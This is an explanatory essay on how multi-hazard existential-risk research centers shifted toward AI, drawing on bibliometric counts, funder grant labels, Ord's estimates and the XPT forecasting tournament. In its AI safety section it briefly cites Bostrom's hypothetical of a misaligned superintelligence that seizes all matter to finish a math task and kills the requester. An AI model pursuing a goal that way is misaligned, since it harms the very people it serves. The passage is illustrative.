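# The shift of broad-mandate existential-risk centers toward AI

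## What the centers were founded to study

A small group of research organizations studies events that could kill a large part of humanity or end civilization, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, environmental collapse, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them set out to cover several of these dangers, which makes them broad-mandate centers, unlike institutes that work only on arms control or only on disease. AI has taken up a growing share of their work, most visibly after 2015 and again after 2022. The size of this shift depends partly on the starting point, and therefore on what the founders meant to study.

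### Two kinds of catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people are in danger), intensity (how badly each would suffer) and probability. It defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse from which nobody ever rebuilt would also count, even if millions of people survived. Bostrom's example from recent history is an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan because humanity as a whole would recover from it.

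"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term than "existential risk". Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, applied it to anything that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They set no exact threshold, but considered a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses too small and one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses large enough, even if some region escapes unharmed. The Spanish flu was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, and the same would be true of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that killed 10 million people. Every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes would leave humanity able to recover.

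The definitions of existential risk and global catastrophic risk have never quite settled. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* quotes an early website of the Cambridge center that defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species", which excludes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a common definition of global catastrophic risk is now the death of a significant fraction of all humans, or a significant loss of well-being worldwide. For comparison, ten million deaths would be little more than a tenth of one percent of the people now alive. The choice of term affects what people research. Someone who wants to prevent global catastrophes has good reason to work on regional nuclear war, while someone who counts only existential ones can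 leave much of that work to others.

Both founding texts covered AI, but neither made it the main concern. In 2002 Bostrom offered a rough ranking of the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, meant more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear holocaust second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, followed by engineered pathogens. The 2008 volume has thirteen chapters on particular dangers, from super-volcanoes to totalitarianism, and one is about AI.

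Bostrom and Cirkovic also explained why such different risks should be studied together. They argued partly that different disasters can do damage in similar ways. A large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate, and in many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes afterwards, through the breakdown of social order. They also wrote that attention is scarce, and that people who look at risks one at a time may become "unduly fixated on the one or two dangers" that happen to be in fashion, while neglecting others that are worse or easier to reduce. If the point of a broad view is to compare risks, though, a center that compares them honestly may still end up putting most of its effort into one.

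### The organizations

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the oldest of the group, began with a single subject, nuclear weapons. Eugene Rabinowitch, John Simpson and other scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, started it in Chicago in September 1945. According to the Nuclear Museum, they felt that they "could not remain aloof to the consequences of their work". The first issue was a six-page newsletter, as the Bulletin recalled on its fiftieth anniversary. Its *Journal overview* now also lists climate change, energy demand and "disruptive technologies", so the Bulletin's broad mandate came later.

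Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024), a long-time member, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that its purpose was to study "big-picture questions for human civilization", and warns that this closing history is neither unbiased nor complete. The remit was wider than catastrophe. The institute's first major project, with European Union funding, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and catastrophic risk was one of three interests that took shape over the first few years, along with emerging technologies and how to reason about such uncertain matters. In the first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom described the research agenda as "opportunistic", meaning that the staff would take up whichever questions they expected would most help humanity navigate its future. The institute's later move toward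 AI is therefore hard to call a departure from its mission.

Seth Baum, a risk scholar, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 to study global catastrophic risks. Baum (2009), in his review of the Oxford volume, had already described these as "risks of the highest magnitude, regardless of their probability", a description that singles out no particular hazard. A 2014 paper he wrote with the earth system modeler Itsuki Handoh is an early example of his range. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe it as combining catastrophic risk with the idea of planetary boundaries, limits beyond which human pressure on the Earth becomes dangerous.

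Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2012. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research*, the center now studies dangers that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilization, and looks for ways to reduce them. Its subjects include dangers from emerging technologies and human activity. The center shares its parent institute with two others that work on AI alone. A count of AI work "at Cambridge" will therefore differ greatly depending on whether it covers this center or all three.

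The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014. Its name is as general as the others, but AI was prominent in its work almost from the start. Sandberg remembers it for two influential AI conferences, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. A large amount of AI work in its later years is therefore weaker evidence of a change of course than it is for the other centers.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how people would eat after a global disaster. The problem goes back to research in the early 1980s on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight and causes harvests to fail around the world. A super-eruption or an asteroid could darken the sky in much the same way, so preparing for one of these disasters partly prepares for the others. ALLFED therefore has to consider several causes, but it works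 on a single consequence, the loss of food.

### Where the money and the people came from

Much of the field's later growth came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Beard and Torres trace its organized form to Giving What We Can. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded it after he decided to give away a significant part of his income and others asked how to do the same. Members first raised money to fight global poverty and tropical diseases such as malaria. Some then turned to the suffering of farmed animals, and others to the far future.

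The turn to the far future rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if future people matter as much as present people, and if most of the people who will ever live are still to come, then whether they get to live, and how well, matters more than almost anything else one could affect. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. Anyone who accepts both premises will find preventing extinction very important. Many philosophers reject the first premise and hold that we owe far more to people who exist than to people who merely might.

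Effective altruists also brought a method for choosing among causes. They ask how important, tractable, and neglected a problem is, where neglected means that it receives little money and work relative to its size. Beard and Torres write that many longtermists in the movement came to favor AI safety over nuclear security and climate change by this test, though they did not necessarily believe that AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Biological risks also scored well.

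Money and people from the effective altruism movement supported the Oxford institute and helped found the Cambridge center and the Future of Life Institute. Beard and Torres, whose history runs to 2020, give an informed impression rather than a count that effective altruists with longtermist convictions made up a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority". They also suspect that some researchers kept their criticisms of the movement to themselves for fear that resources would go elsewhere. This is hard to prove, but if it is true, the field's apparent agreement about priorities may hide some dissent.

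Effective altruism explains the growth of these centers better than their founding. The Bulletin is about sixty years older than the movement. James Martin, the donor behind the Oxford Martin School, provided the first funding for the Oxford institute. He saw the present century as a "make or break" one with many interwoven challenges. In those early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director.

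### AI safety, AI governance and the two dividing dates

Most work on AI at these centers is in AI safety or AI governance. AI safety is technical work on making AI systems do what their designers intend and not cause serious harm, such as training a system to refuse to help with a bioweapon. Its best-known puzzle, the control problem, is how to build a machine that is far more intelligent than people but has goals that still agree with human values. In 2002 Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question. AI governance is research and policy work on the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI, such as a law that requires companies to report accidents. Both fields cover present systems and artificial general intelligence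 (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The first dividing date is 2015, by which time AI risk had attracted readers and money from outside the centers. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014 and was a bestseller. The Puerto Rico conference and the first large grants for AI safety research followed in 2015. Interest inside the centers began earlier, and the Oxford institute had started its own turn to AI by 2011.

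The second dividing date is 2022. In November of that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use without technical knowledge. Until then, most warnings about advanced AI had concerned machines that nobody had built, and most of the people who discussed them were specialists. After the release, politicians and journalists could try a real product, and an organization with something to say about AI could expect an audience.

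Both dates are useful for a before-and-after comparison, but the comparison does not identify a cause. If a center did more AI work in 2023 than in 2021, the reason may be ChatGPT, a grant agreed two years earlier, or a director who had changed her mind long before.

### What can shift, and by how much

A center can shift toward AI in its research, funding, staff or public messaging, and one can change without the others. An institute might keep publishing about volcanoes and famine while its director gives interviews only about AI. A donor might triple its AI budget two years before any additional AI papers appear.

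In all four it matters whether one is talking about share or level. Share is the proportion of a total that goes to AI; level is the absolute amount. Take an invented center with ten researchers, two on AI and eight on other risks, and two possible futures for it:

| | Researchers on AI | Researchers on other risks | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Later, if the center grows to 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
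| Later, if the center stays at 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |

AI's share triples in both futures, from 20 to 60 percent, but the number of people working on other risks doubles in the center that grew and halves in the one that did not. Reporting only AI's share leaves out this difference, which a specialist in pandemics or nuclear war would most want to know.

Even the number of researchers working on other risks does not show whether AI has crowded out that work. Crowding out means that work on one risk shrinks, compared with what would otherwise have happened, because money, people or attention went to another. Suppose that without AI, the larger center's donors would still have paid for thirty new researchers, all working on other risks. Then sixteen is a loss, although it is twice the original eight. Suppose instead that the donors came only because of AI, and that some of their money also went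 to work on other risks. Then the center has the extra eight because of the donors' interest in AI. The head count is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the donors would have done without AI.

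## How much of the research is about AI

Research output is the easiest part of the shift to check, because publications are dated and publicly cataloged. The fullest count, by Jehn and colleagues, covers the whole literature on global catastrophic and existential risk, not individual centers. AI was the largest topic, with about a quarter of the publications in most years. Jehn and colleagues did not find the steep rise that talk of a shift toward AI would suggest.

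### How the count works

On 3 July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly work, for every document containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The search covered titles, abstracts, and full texts where the catalog had them, and returned 3,437 documents.

They sorted these by topic using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. Rarely cited works count for more. Suppose two papers both cite a study of crop failure that no other document in the collection cites. That shared reference adds one half to the strength of their link. If they also both cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, which 200 documents in the collection cite, that adds only one two-hundredth. Without this weighting, a few famous works would link almost all the documents. A program then grouped strongly linked documents into clusters.

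About half of the documents shared too few references with the rest for the program to place them, so the team looked through those by hand. Each author then read the titles and abstracts in the clusters. They removed eight clusters that most of them thought irrelevant, as a cluster of papers about the "existential risk" an illness poses to a patient might be, and three small ones after closer reading. The remaining ten clusters held 1,105 documents, about a third of those the search had returned. They cover AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, biotechnology, food security, transhumanism, risk management, reasoning about risk, and the field's foundations.

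How much of the research counts as being about AI depends a good deal on judgment. In the open peer review of the draft by Jehn and colleagues, one referee called the methods solid but thought another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results.

### A stable quarter

The literature grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI had the most publications, with climate change a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, largely because its specialists had built a separate literature long before either search term existed.

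Before 2010 the foundations and governance clusters dominated. Jehn and colleagues write that the proportions "have stayed fairly similar" since then. Governance shrank steadily, food security appeared in 2015, and pandemic research jumped in 2020, but AI did not gain a clear lead over the others.

The number of AI publications can rise sharply even if their share stays the same. If AI's share stayed at a quarter as annual output grew from 10 documents to 150, AI publications rose roughly fifteenfold, from two or three a year to about 38, and publications on other subjects rose from seven or eight a year to more than 110. Published work on other subjects therefore did not shrink as AI work grew, at least up to 2023, though a count can't show whether it would have grown faster without AI. The early shares are also unreliable, because in a year with ten documents one extra paper changes the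 share by about ten percentage points.

Jehn and colleagues write that the field's attention to AI "has intensified over time", even though the AI cluster's share barely changes. Both can be true, because the method puts each document in only one cluster, and nearly all the other clusters contain some discussion of AI. For instance, a paper by Tzachor and colleagues (2020) on the ethics of using AI tools in a pandemic is grouped with the pandemic papers. Discussion of AI could therefore increase in the other clusters without the AI cluster growing relative to them.

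The AI cluster is a poor measure of how many researchers fear an AI catastrophe. It includes work on near-term harms and on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. It also includes Müller and Cannon (2022), who criticize the argument for existential risk from AI, and would include a paper urging the field to worry about something else.

Timing may also explain part of the puzzle. The search took place nineteen months after ChatGPT's release, so it covered only one full calendar year of later research, and academic publishing is slow. The review by Jehn and colleagues came out in July 2025, a year after their search. A project begun in early 2023 because of ChatGPT could easily have missed the cutoff.

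One weakness of that explanation is that a sudden change of interest can show up in the count within the same year. In 2020, the number of new pandemic documents rose while every other cluster fell or stood still. There was no comparable change for AI in 2023. The comparison is not entirely fair, because journals hurried COVID-19 papers into print, but it suggests that people who publish under these two terms had not turned to AI in large numbers by the end of 2023.

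A count of documents also gives a bestseller and a short comment equal weight. *Superintelligence* has more citations than the works that introduced the terms existential risk and global catastrophic risk, so a ranking by influence would probably make AI more prominent. Most of the food security papers come from a small group that includes many of the field's most prolific authors. Several of them work at ALLFED, as does Jehn. A change in ALLFED's budget could therefore alter the balance of the whole literature.

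### Work outside the two search terms

Much technical research on AI safety never reaches a journal. People post it on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which OpenAlex does not cover. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Kirchner and colleagues, who gathered AI safety research from many sources and found only a small fraction of it in the usual academic outlets. Leaving this work out understates AI's share of the research.

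Other omissions raise AI's measured share. Jehn's review leaves out a paper he co-wrote on seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war, because it mentions neither search term. The review also omits recent climate simulations of nuclear winter and most research on extreme climate change. These literatures are large, and adding all of them would push AI's share well below a quarter, though most of the researchers involved have no connection with the broad-mandate centers.

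Some of the documents the search returned are irrelevant, because writers also use "existential risk" for threats to a single person or an industry. Screening did not remove all of these false positives from the yearly totals. "Global catastrophic risk" produces fewer of them, since hardly anyone uses the term outside the field.

An omission matters to the question of a shift mainly if it grows over time, because it would then hide a trend. There is some evidence of a growing omission. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three scholarly databases for AI safety terms such as value alignment, interpretability and reward hacking, adjusting their queries until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant. Among publications up to 2019, they found a significant increase in activity from 2015 and hardly any work on AI policy before 2018.

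Most of that growth has little to do with catastrophe. Interpretability, the study of how to explain a system's outputs, contributed the most, and Juric and colleagues attribute much of the interest in the growing topics to near-term uses in fields like medicine and transport. They also warn that growth in the number of publication outlets inflates such counts. Still, AI safety research was expanding quickly after 2015, and a search for "existential risk" would find only the work that uses the phrase. Any search would also miss most of the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works only on AI, because the institute had decided not to publish it for security reasons.

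### A wider search, and disagreement about what belongs

An earlier project at Cambridge used a broader search. For *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues searched the Scopus database for 29 phrases, including "human extinction", "end of civilization" and "doom". Volunteers then read the abstracts and decided which publications were about a global catastrophe. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, 2,313 of which were judged relevant by at least one of them.

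The readers often disagreed about which publications were relevant. At least two people looked at 5,961 of the publications. At least one reader found 1,722 of these relevant, but two readers agreed on only 628. Among publications that at least one reader found relevant, average agreement was 56 percent, meaning that readers were about evenly split on whether such a paper belonged to the field.

Agreement also depended on the risk. It was highest for biotechnology, at 74 percent, and significantly above average for AI and climate change. For war or terrorism and for ecosystem failure, it was no better than average. Shackelford and colleagues cautiously concluded that some risks may define the field more than others, and warned against marginalizing the rest. A researcher who keeps only the papers that several readers accept will therefore lose more of the work on war than of the work on AI,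 which raises AI's share of the papers counted.

The two projects also classify documents differently, so AI shares from one cannot simply be used to extend a series from the other. Shackelford and colleagues let readers tag a paper with several risks, so a paper on AI and nuclear weapons can count toward both, and the shares can add up to more than 100 percent. Jehn and colleagues assign each document to one cluster.

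The Cambridge results stop in 2018, too early to test what happened after ChatGPT, but the underlying bibliography kept growing. *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, the project's public site from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), offers the list for download and has issued monthly updates since June 2019. Anyone could use the list to calculate AI's yearly share of the research through 2022 and beyond.

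Anyone counting the papers would also need to read them. *Concept Mapping for CSER's "TERRA" Project* (Haselwimmer, 2020) plotted the same collection by the wording of its abstracts. Several papers turned out to be included because a single reader had wrongly marked them as relevant. On the map of the unscreened search results, few of the papers around the label "Pandemic" concerned infectious disease, and some of those around "Societal collapse" were about physical structures collapsing.

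### Counting one center

The counts so far cover the literature as a whole, not individual centers. OpenAlex cannot provide counts by center because it records authors' affiliations only down to the level of the university. Its data can link a paper to Oxford or Cambridge, but not to a specific institute. Nobody appears to have published a year-by-year AI share for any of the broad-mandate centers. Calculating one would require classifying the papers on the centers' own publication lists by a fixed coding rule.

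The instructions that CSER wrote for its volunteers supply most of such a rule. Superintelligence goes under AI, synthetic biology under biotechnology, natural pandemics under biological disaster, and nuclear winter under war or terrorism. A paper on autonomous weapons may belong to both AI and war. For a count of one center, four additions would help:

- Count each research publication once, in the year it first appeared, and code it by the risk that takes up most of its abstract.
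- Code it as AI if AI is the danger or the thing to be governed, and not if the researchers merely used AI as a tool.
- Split a paper evenly between two risks if it gives them equal weight.
- Put work on catastrophe in general in a class of its own, and keep that class in the total.

Whether papers on catastrophe in general are counted can change AI's share a good deal. If a hypothetical center published twenty papers in a year, with six on AI, eight on other specific risks and six on catastrophe in general, AI's share would be 30 percent of all twenty but 43 percent without the general papers.

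This rule would allow the following counts from 2012 for the three oldest centers founded to study catastrophic risk in general or the human future more broadly.

| Center | Years a count could cover | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2012 to 2024, when it closed | Its list gives no clear criteria for inclusion, and its remit went beyond catastrophe |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2012 to the present | Its list gives no clear criteria either, and one very productive author, Seth Baum, could sway the result |
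| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 to the present | Two sister institutes work only on AI, and TERRA covers the whole field, not the center's own output |

Shackelford and colleagues, who made the remark about criteria, found the first two lists useful but not systematic. If a center began to list blog posts or policy briefs halfway through the period, its AI share could change without any change in the research. Averaging over several years is safer for a small center, since one paper is a tenth of the total when it publishes ten a year.

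Staff pages are a second measure, and would probably show a shift toward AI sooner than publications, because a center can hire people long before they publish. One could compare archived copies of the page from the same month each year, classifying each researcher by main topic. The main count should exclude visitors and unpaid affiliates, so that honorary fellows aren't mistaken for specialists the center employs.

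Grants come even earlier. A three-year grant should be spread over its three years, because counting it all in the first year would show a false surge followed by a drop. It is harder to decide what a grant is for.

### Two grants and their labels

Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, sorted its grants by focus area. Relying on those labels alone could misstate its spending on AI, as two grants from 2025 illustrate.

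Judging by title alone, two Open Philanthropy grants each seem to belong in the other's category. Global Shield received $2,320,000 for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy", a title that names no particular hazard, but Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". ERA received $2,344,072 for AI fellowships, but Open Philanthropy filed that grant under a general heading, "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

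These two grants and two others with a clear purpose, $2,995,207 in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $4,600,000 for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, total $12,259,279. AI's share of that total depends entirely on how one classifies the first two.

| How the two grants are classified | Counted as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| By the funder's labels | $5,315,207 | 43% |
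| Global Shield moved out of AI | $2,995,207 | 24% |
| ERA's fellowships moved into AI | $7,659,279 | 62% |
| Both moved | $5,339,279 | 44% |

The AI share of the same four grants can range from 24 to 62 percent, depending on how two of them are labeled. Correcting both labels barely changes the share, but only because the two grants are nearly the same size. Someone who corrects only the label they disagree with will shift the share substantially in the direction they expected.

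Reclassifying a whole grant may also go too far. Advocacy on catastrophic risks in general can include a lot of work on AI, and the funder may have known when it chose the label that most of Global Shield's work would be on AI. The grant's title and label are both evidence of its purpose, but neither is conclusive. A careful count would be based on what the recipient did with the money, or given as a range if that can't be found.

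Other grants are also oddly labeled. Good Ancestors Policy's $580,236 grant for advocacy has the same title as Global Shield's and is also listed under AI, while $209,765 for the Cambridge AI Safety Hub is listed under general capacity building. An $885,000 grant for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin is listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Such cases may matter little in a total of hundreds of millions of dollars, but one label can decide the result for a single center with a handful of donors.

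### When an AI team leaves

A center's AI share can also fall because its AI work has succeeded and its researchers leave to found their own organization. For example, a hypothetical institute has twenty researchers, and twelve of them (60 percent) work on AI. If eight of those twelve leave to start an AI organization, the institute has twelve researchers left, four of them on AI, and its AI share drops to 33 percent. Across the two organizations, twelve of the twenty researchers still work on AI.

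Something similar happened at Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance team left to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is also in the basket above. Its grants no longer count as money for a broad-mandate center. A chart of the institute alone would therefore show a retreat from AI just as the team had grown strong enough to operate independently. A chart with two lines would fix this, one for the center as it stood each year and one that continues to include any team that left. A count of the whole literature avoids the problem because a paper on AI governance counts the same wherever its author works.

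## The argument that AI deserves priority over other risks

People who favor the shift toward AI usually compare what an extra dollar or researcher would achieve in each field. They argue that either would achieve more in AI, because AI is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe and few people work on preventing one.

### Good done per dollar

This comparison is the effective altruists' test of importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). Holden Karnofsky devised it around 2013, at the project that later became Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave each of the three a unit, so that they could be multiplied:

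- Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar.

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

"Percent solved" and "percent increase in resources" each appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel.

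Neglectedness matters to the argument because the same amount of money increases a small field's funding by a larger percentage. A million dollars adds 10 percent to a field that spends $10 million a year and 0.1 percent to one that spends $1 billion. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also assumes that people take the best opportunities first, so each dollar does less than the one before and each doubling of resources solves roughly the same further share of the problem.

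This argument gives weight to a field's small size, but the essay *Against neglectedness* objects that effective altruists prize neglectedness with very little justification. 80,000 Hours partly concedes the point, saying that a field's small size is a promising sign only if others ignore the field for bad reasons. For instance, few institutes try to prevent the causes of aging, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

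### Ord's estimates, and where the ranking flips

The best-known estimates of the size of each risk come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10 percent from AI, 3.3 percent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 percent from nuclear war, according to Hadshar's comparison of his estimates with later forecasts. He also put the chance from climate change at 0.1 percent, which other researchers dispute. His total for all risks was one in six.

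Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends $100 million a year on each of these four risks, and that in every field a 1 percent increase in spending removes 0.01 percent of the risk. An extra $1 million spent on AI is then a 1 percent increase, which removes 0.01 percent of a 10 percent risk, or 10 chances in a million.

| Risk | Chance over the century | Removed by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
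| AI, Ord's estimate | 10% | 10 in a million |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 3.3 in a million |
| AI, a tenth of Ord's estimate | 1% | 1 in a million |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.1 in a million |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.1 in a million |

If the risk from AI is less than a third of Ord's estimate, it ranks below engineered pandemics. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his ranking of these two risks is uncertain. AI would still rank above nuclear war if its estimate were cut tenfold.

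Spending can also change the ranking. If the AI field grew to $1 billion a year while the others stayed at $100 million, the extra $1 million would reduce risk by only 1 in a million at Ord's estimate, less than if it were spent on pandemics. If the risk from AI were a tenth of his estimate, the money would reduce risk by the same amount whether it went to AI or nuclear war. The case for prioritizing AI therefore depends as much on whether it is still neglected as on how dangerous it is.

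The example also assumes that all four problems are equally tractable, but nobody knows whether they are. 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires predictions about future work.

People can also easily bias the inputs by accident. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) warns against measuring a problem broadly and the spending on it narrowly. Someone who counts every way AI could ruin the future, but only the budgets of AI safety nonprofits, leaves out whatever companies and governments spend and makes AI look more neglected than it is.

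The same essay describes a second trap, which affects problems with vague borders. Suppose an advocate widens a cause to include neighboring problems that are a thousand times as important but that nobody knows how to solve. By a common rule of thumb, tractability rarely differs by more than a factor of a hundred, so the widened cause would seem at least ten times as good a use of money, even though the next dollar would pay for exactly the same work. This mistake is more likely with broad goals, such as preparing for very rapid AI progress, than with narrow ones, such as stockpiling vaccines.

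### The persuasion tournament

Ord's numbers are one person's judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, collected judgments from 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts on the risks in question.

Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with others in their own group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organizers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again. Because the institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the long-range questions, it rewarded those who best predicted what the other participants would say, and it gave prizes for persuasive written reasoning.

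The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The nuclear medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the biological medians from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the AI medians from Hadshar.

| Chance by 2100 | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts |
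|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |

The experts in each row specialize in that risk, and there were about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only 7 for pathogens. The pathogen figures also come from a separate survey without debate, because organizers feared discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

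Both the experts and the superforecasters ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, which supports AI's place at the top of Ord's list but not the rest of his ranking or his ratios between risks. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord ranked pathogens higher. Ord rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, but both groups rated it only about five times as likely to cause extinction. By the tournament's estimates, if the two problems are equally tractable, the next dollar would no longer be better spent on AI once the AI field's budget exceeded about five times that of the nuclear field.

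The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. People who agree on every probability can therefore still rank the risks differently, depending on whether they focus on existential or global catastrophic risk.

The institute also asked participants how they would divide resources. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. Asked to split $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any catastrophic risk, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the time but should receive less than nuclear risk overall. This is close to the standard argument, but it depends on 2022 funding levels.

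Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, changed neither side's views much. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because a forecast about 2100 could not soon be proved wrong and embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

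The format may also partly explain the failure to agree. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

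### Forecasts since the tournament

The forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172, and found that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and AI experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

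The same check gives little reason to think the experts are also right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, which included energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. The unexpectedly fast progress in AI is a good reason to expect powerful systems sooner, but it doesn't show how dangerous those systems will be.

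The Forecasting Research Institute tried again to find the source of the disagreement, this time with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. It reports that the concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. A group this small and deliberately divided can't represent typical opinion, but its estimates show that informed people can differ by a factor of more than 150, far more than the change needed to reverse the ranking of AI and pandemics.

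### If AGI comes soon

Many people now add an argument about timing. If AGI arrives within a decade, they reason, the decisions that determine whether it goes well will also be made within that decade. They argue that research on slower dangers can wait, because by the time it produces results, AI will either have caused a catastrophe or have made the other problems easier to solve.

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours argued for prioritizing AGI because it could plausibly arrive within the next decade and people have a chance to influence it now, before laws and norms are in place. The organization called its decision a bet that might not succeed and acknowledged that other areas would become more neglected as a result. Until January 2026, its page used the phrase "AGI by 2030". It now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035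 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above one half.

The claim that the other risks can wait is the weak step in the argument. Climate change does most of its damage slowly, but a nuclear war could start this year. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5 percent and of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 percent. Even the specialists put the nuclear risk by 2030 at 1 percent and the AI risk at 0.35 percent, and they did not rate AI as the higher risk until their forecasts for 2050. Anyone who has shortened their AI timelines since 2022 should raise the AI figures, but shorter timelines don't lower the nuclear ones, and some people expect AI to raise them.

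People who agree that AGI will arrive early can also disagree about how dangerous it would be. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. These are large increases, but the superforecasters' median was still far below Ord's 10 percent.

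Short timelines do support a preference for work that produces results quickly. 80,000 Hours itself suggests that people consider shorter horizons whatever cause they work on. A plan for feeding people after a nuclear winter meets this standard if a government could adopt it within two years, but a twenty-year program in AI theory may not. Postponing work also has a drawback that is often missing from the argument. If a nuclear team disbands in 2026 and AGI hasn't come by 2040, the team's members will have found other careers, and the field will have to train new people while the danger continues.

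### How much weight the numbers can bear

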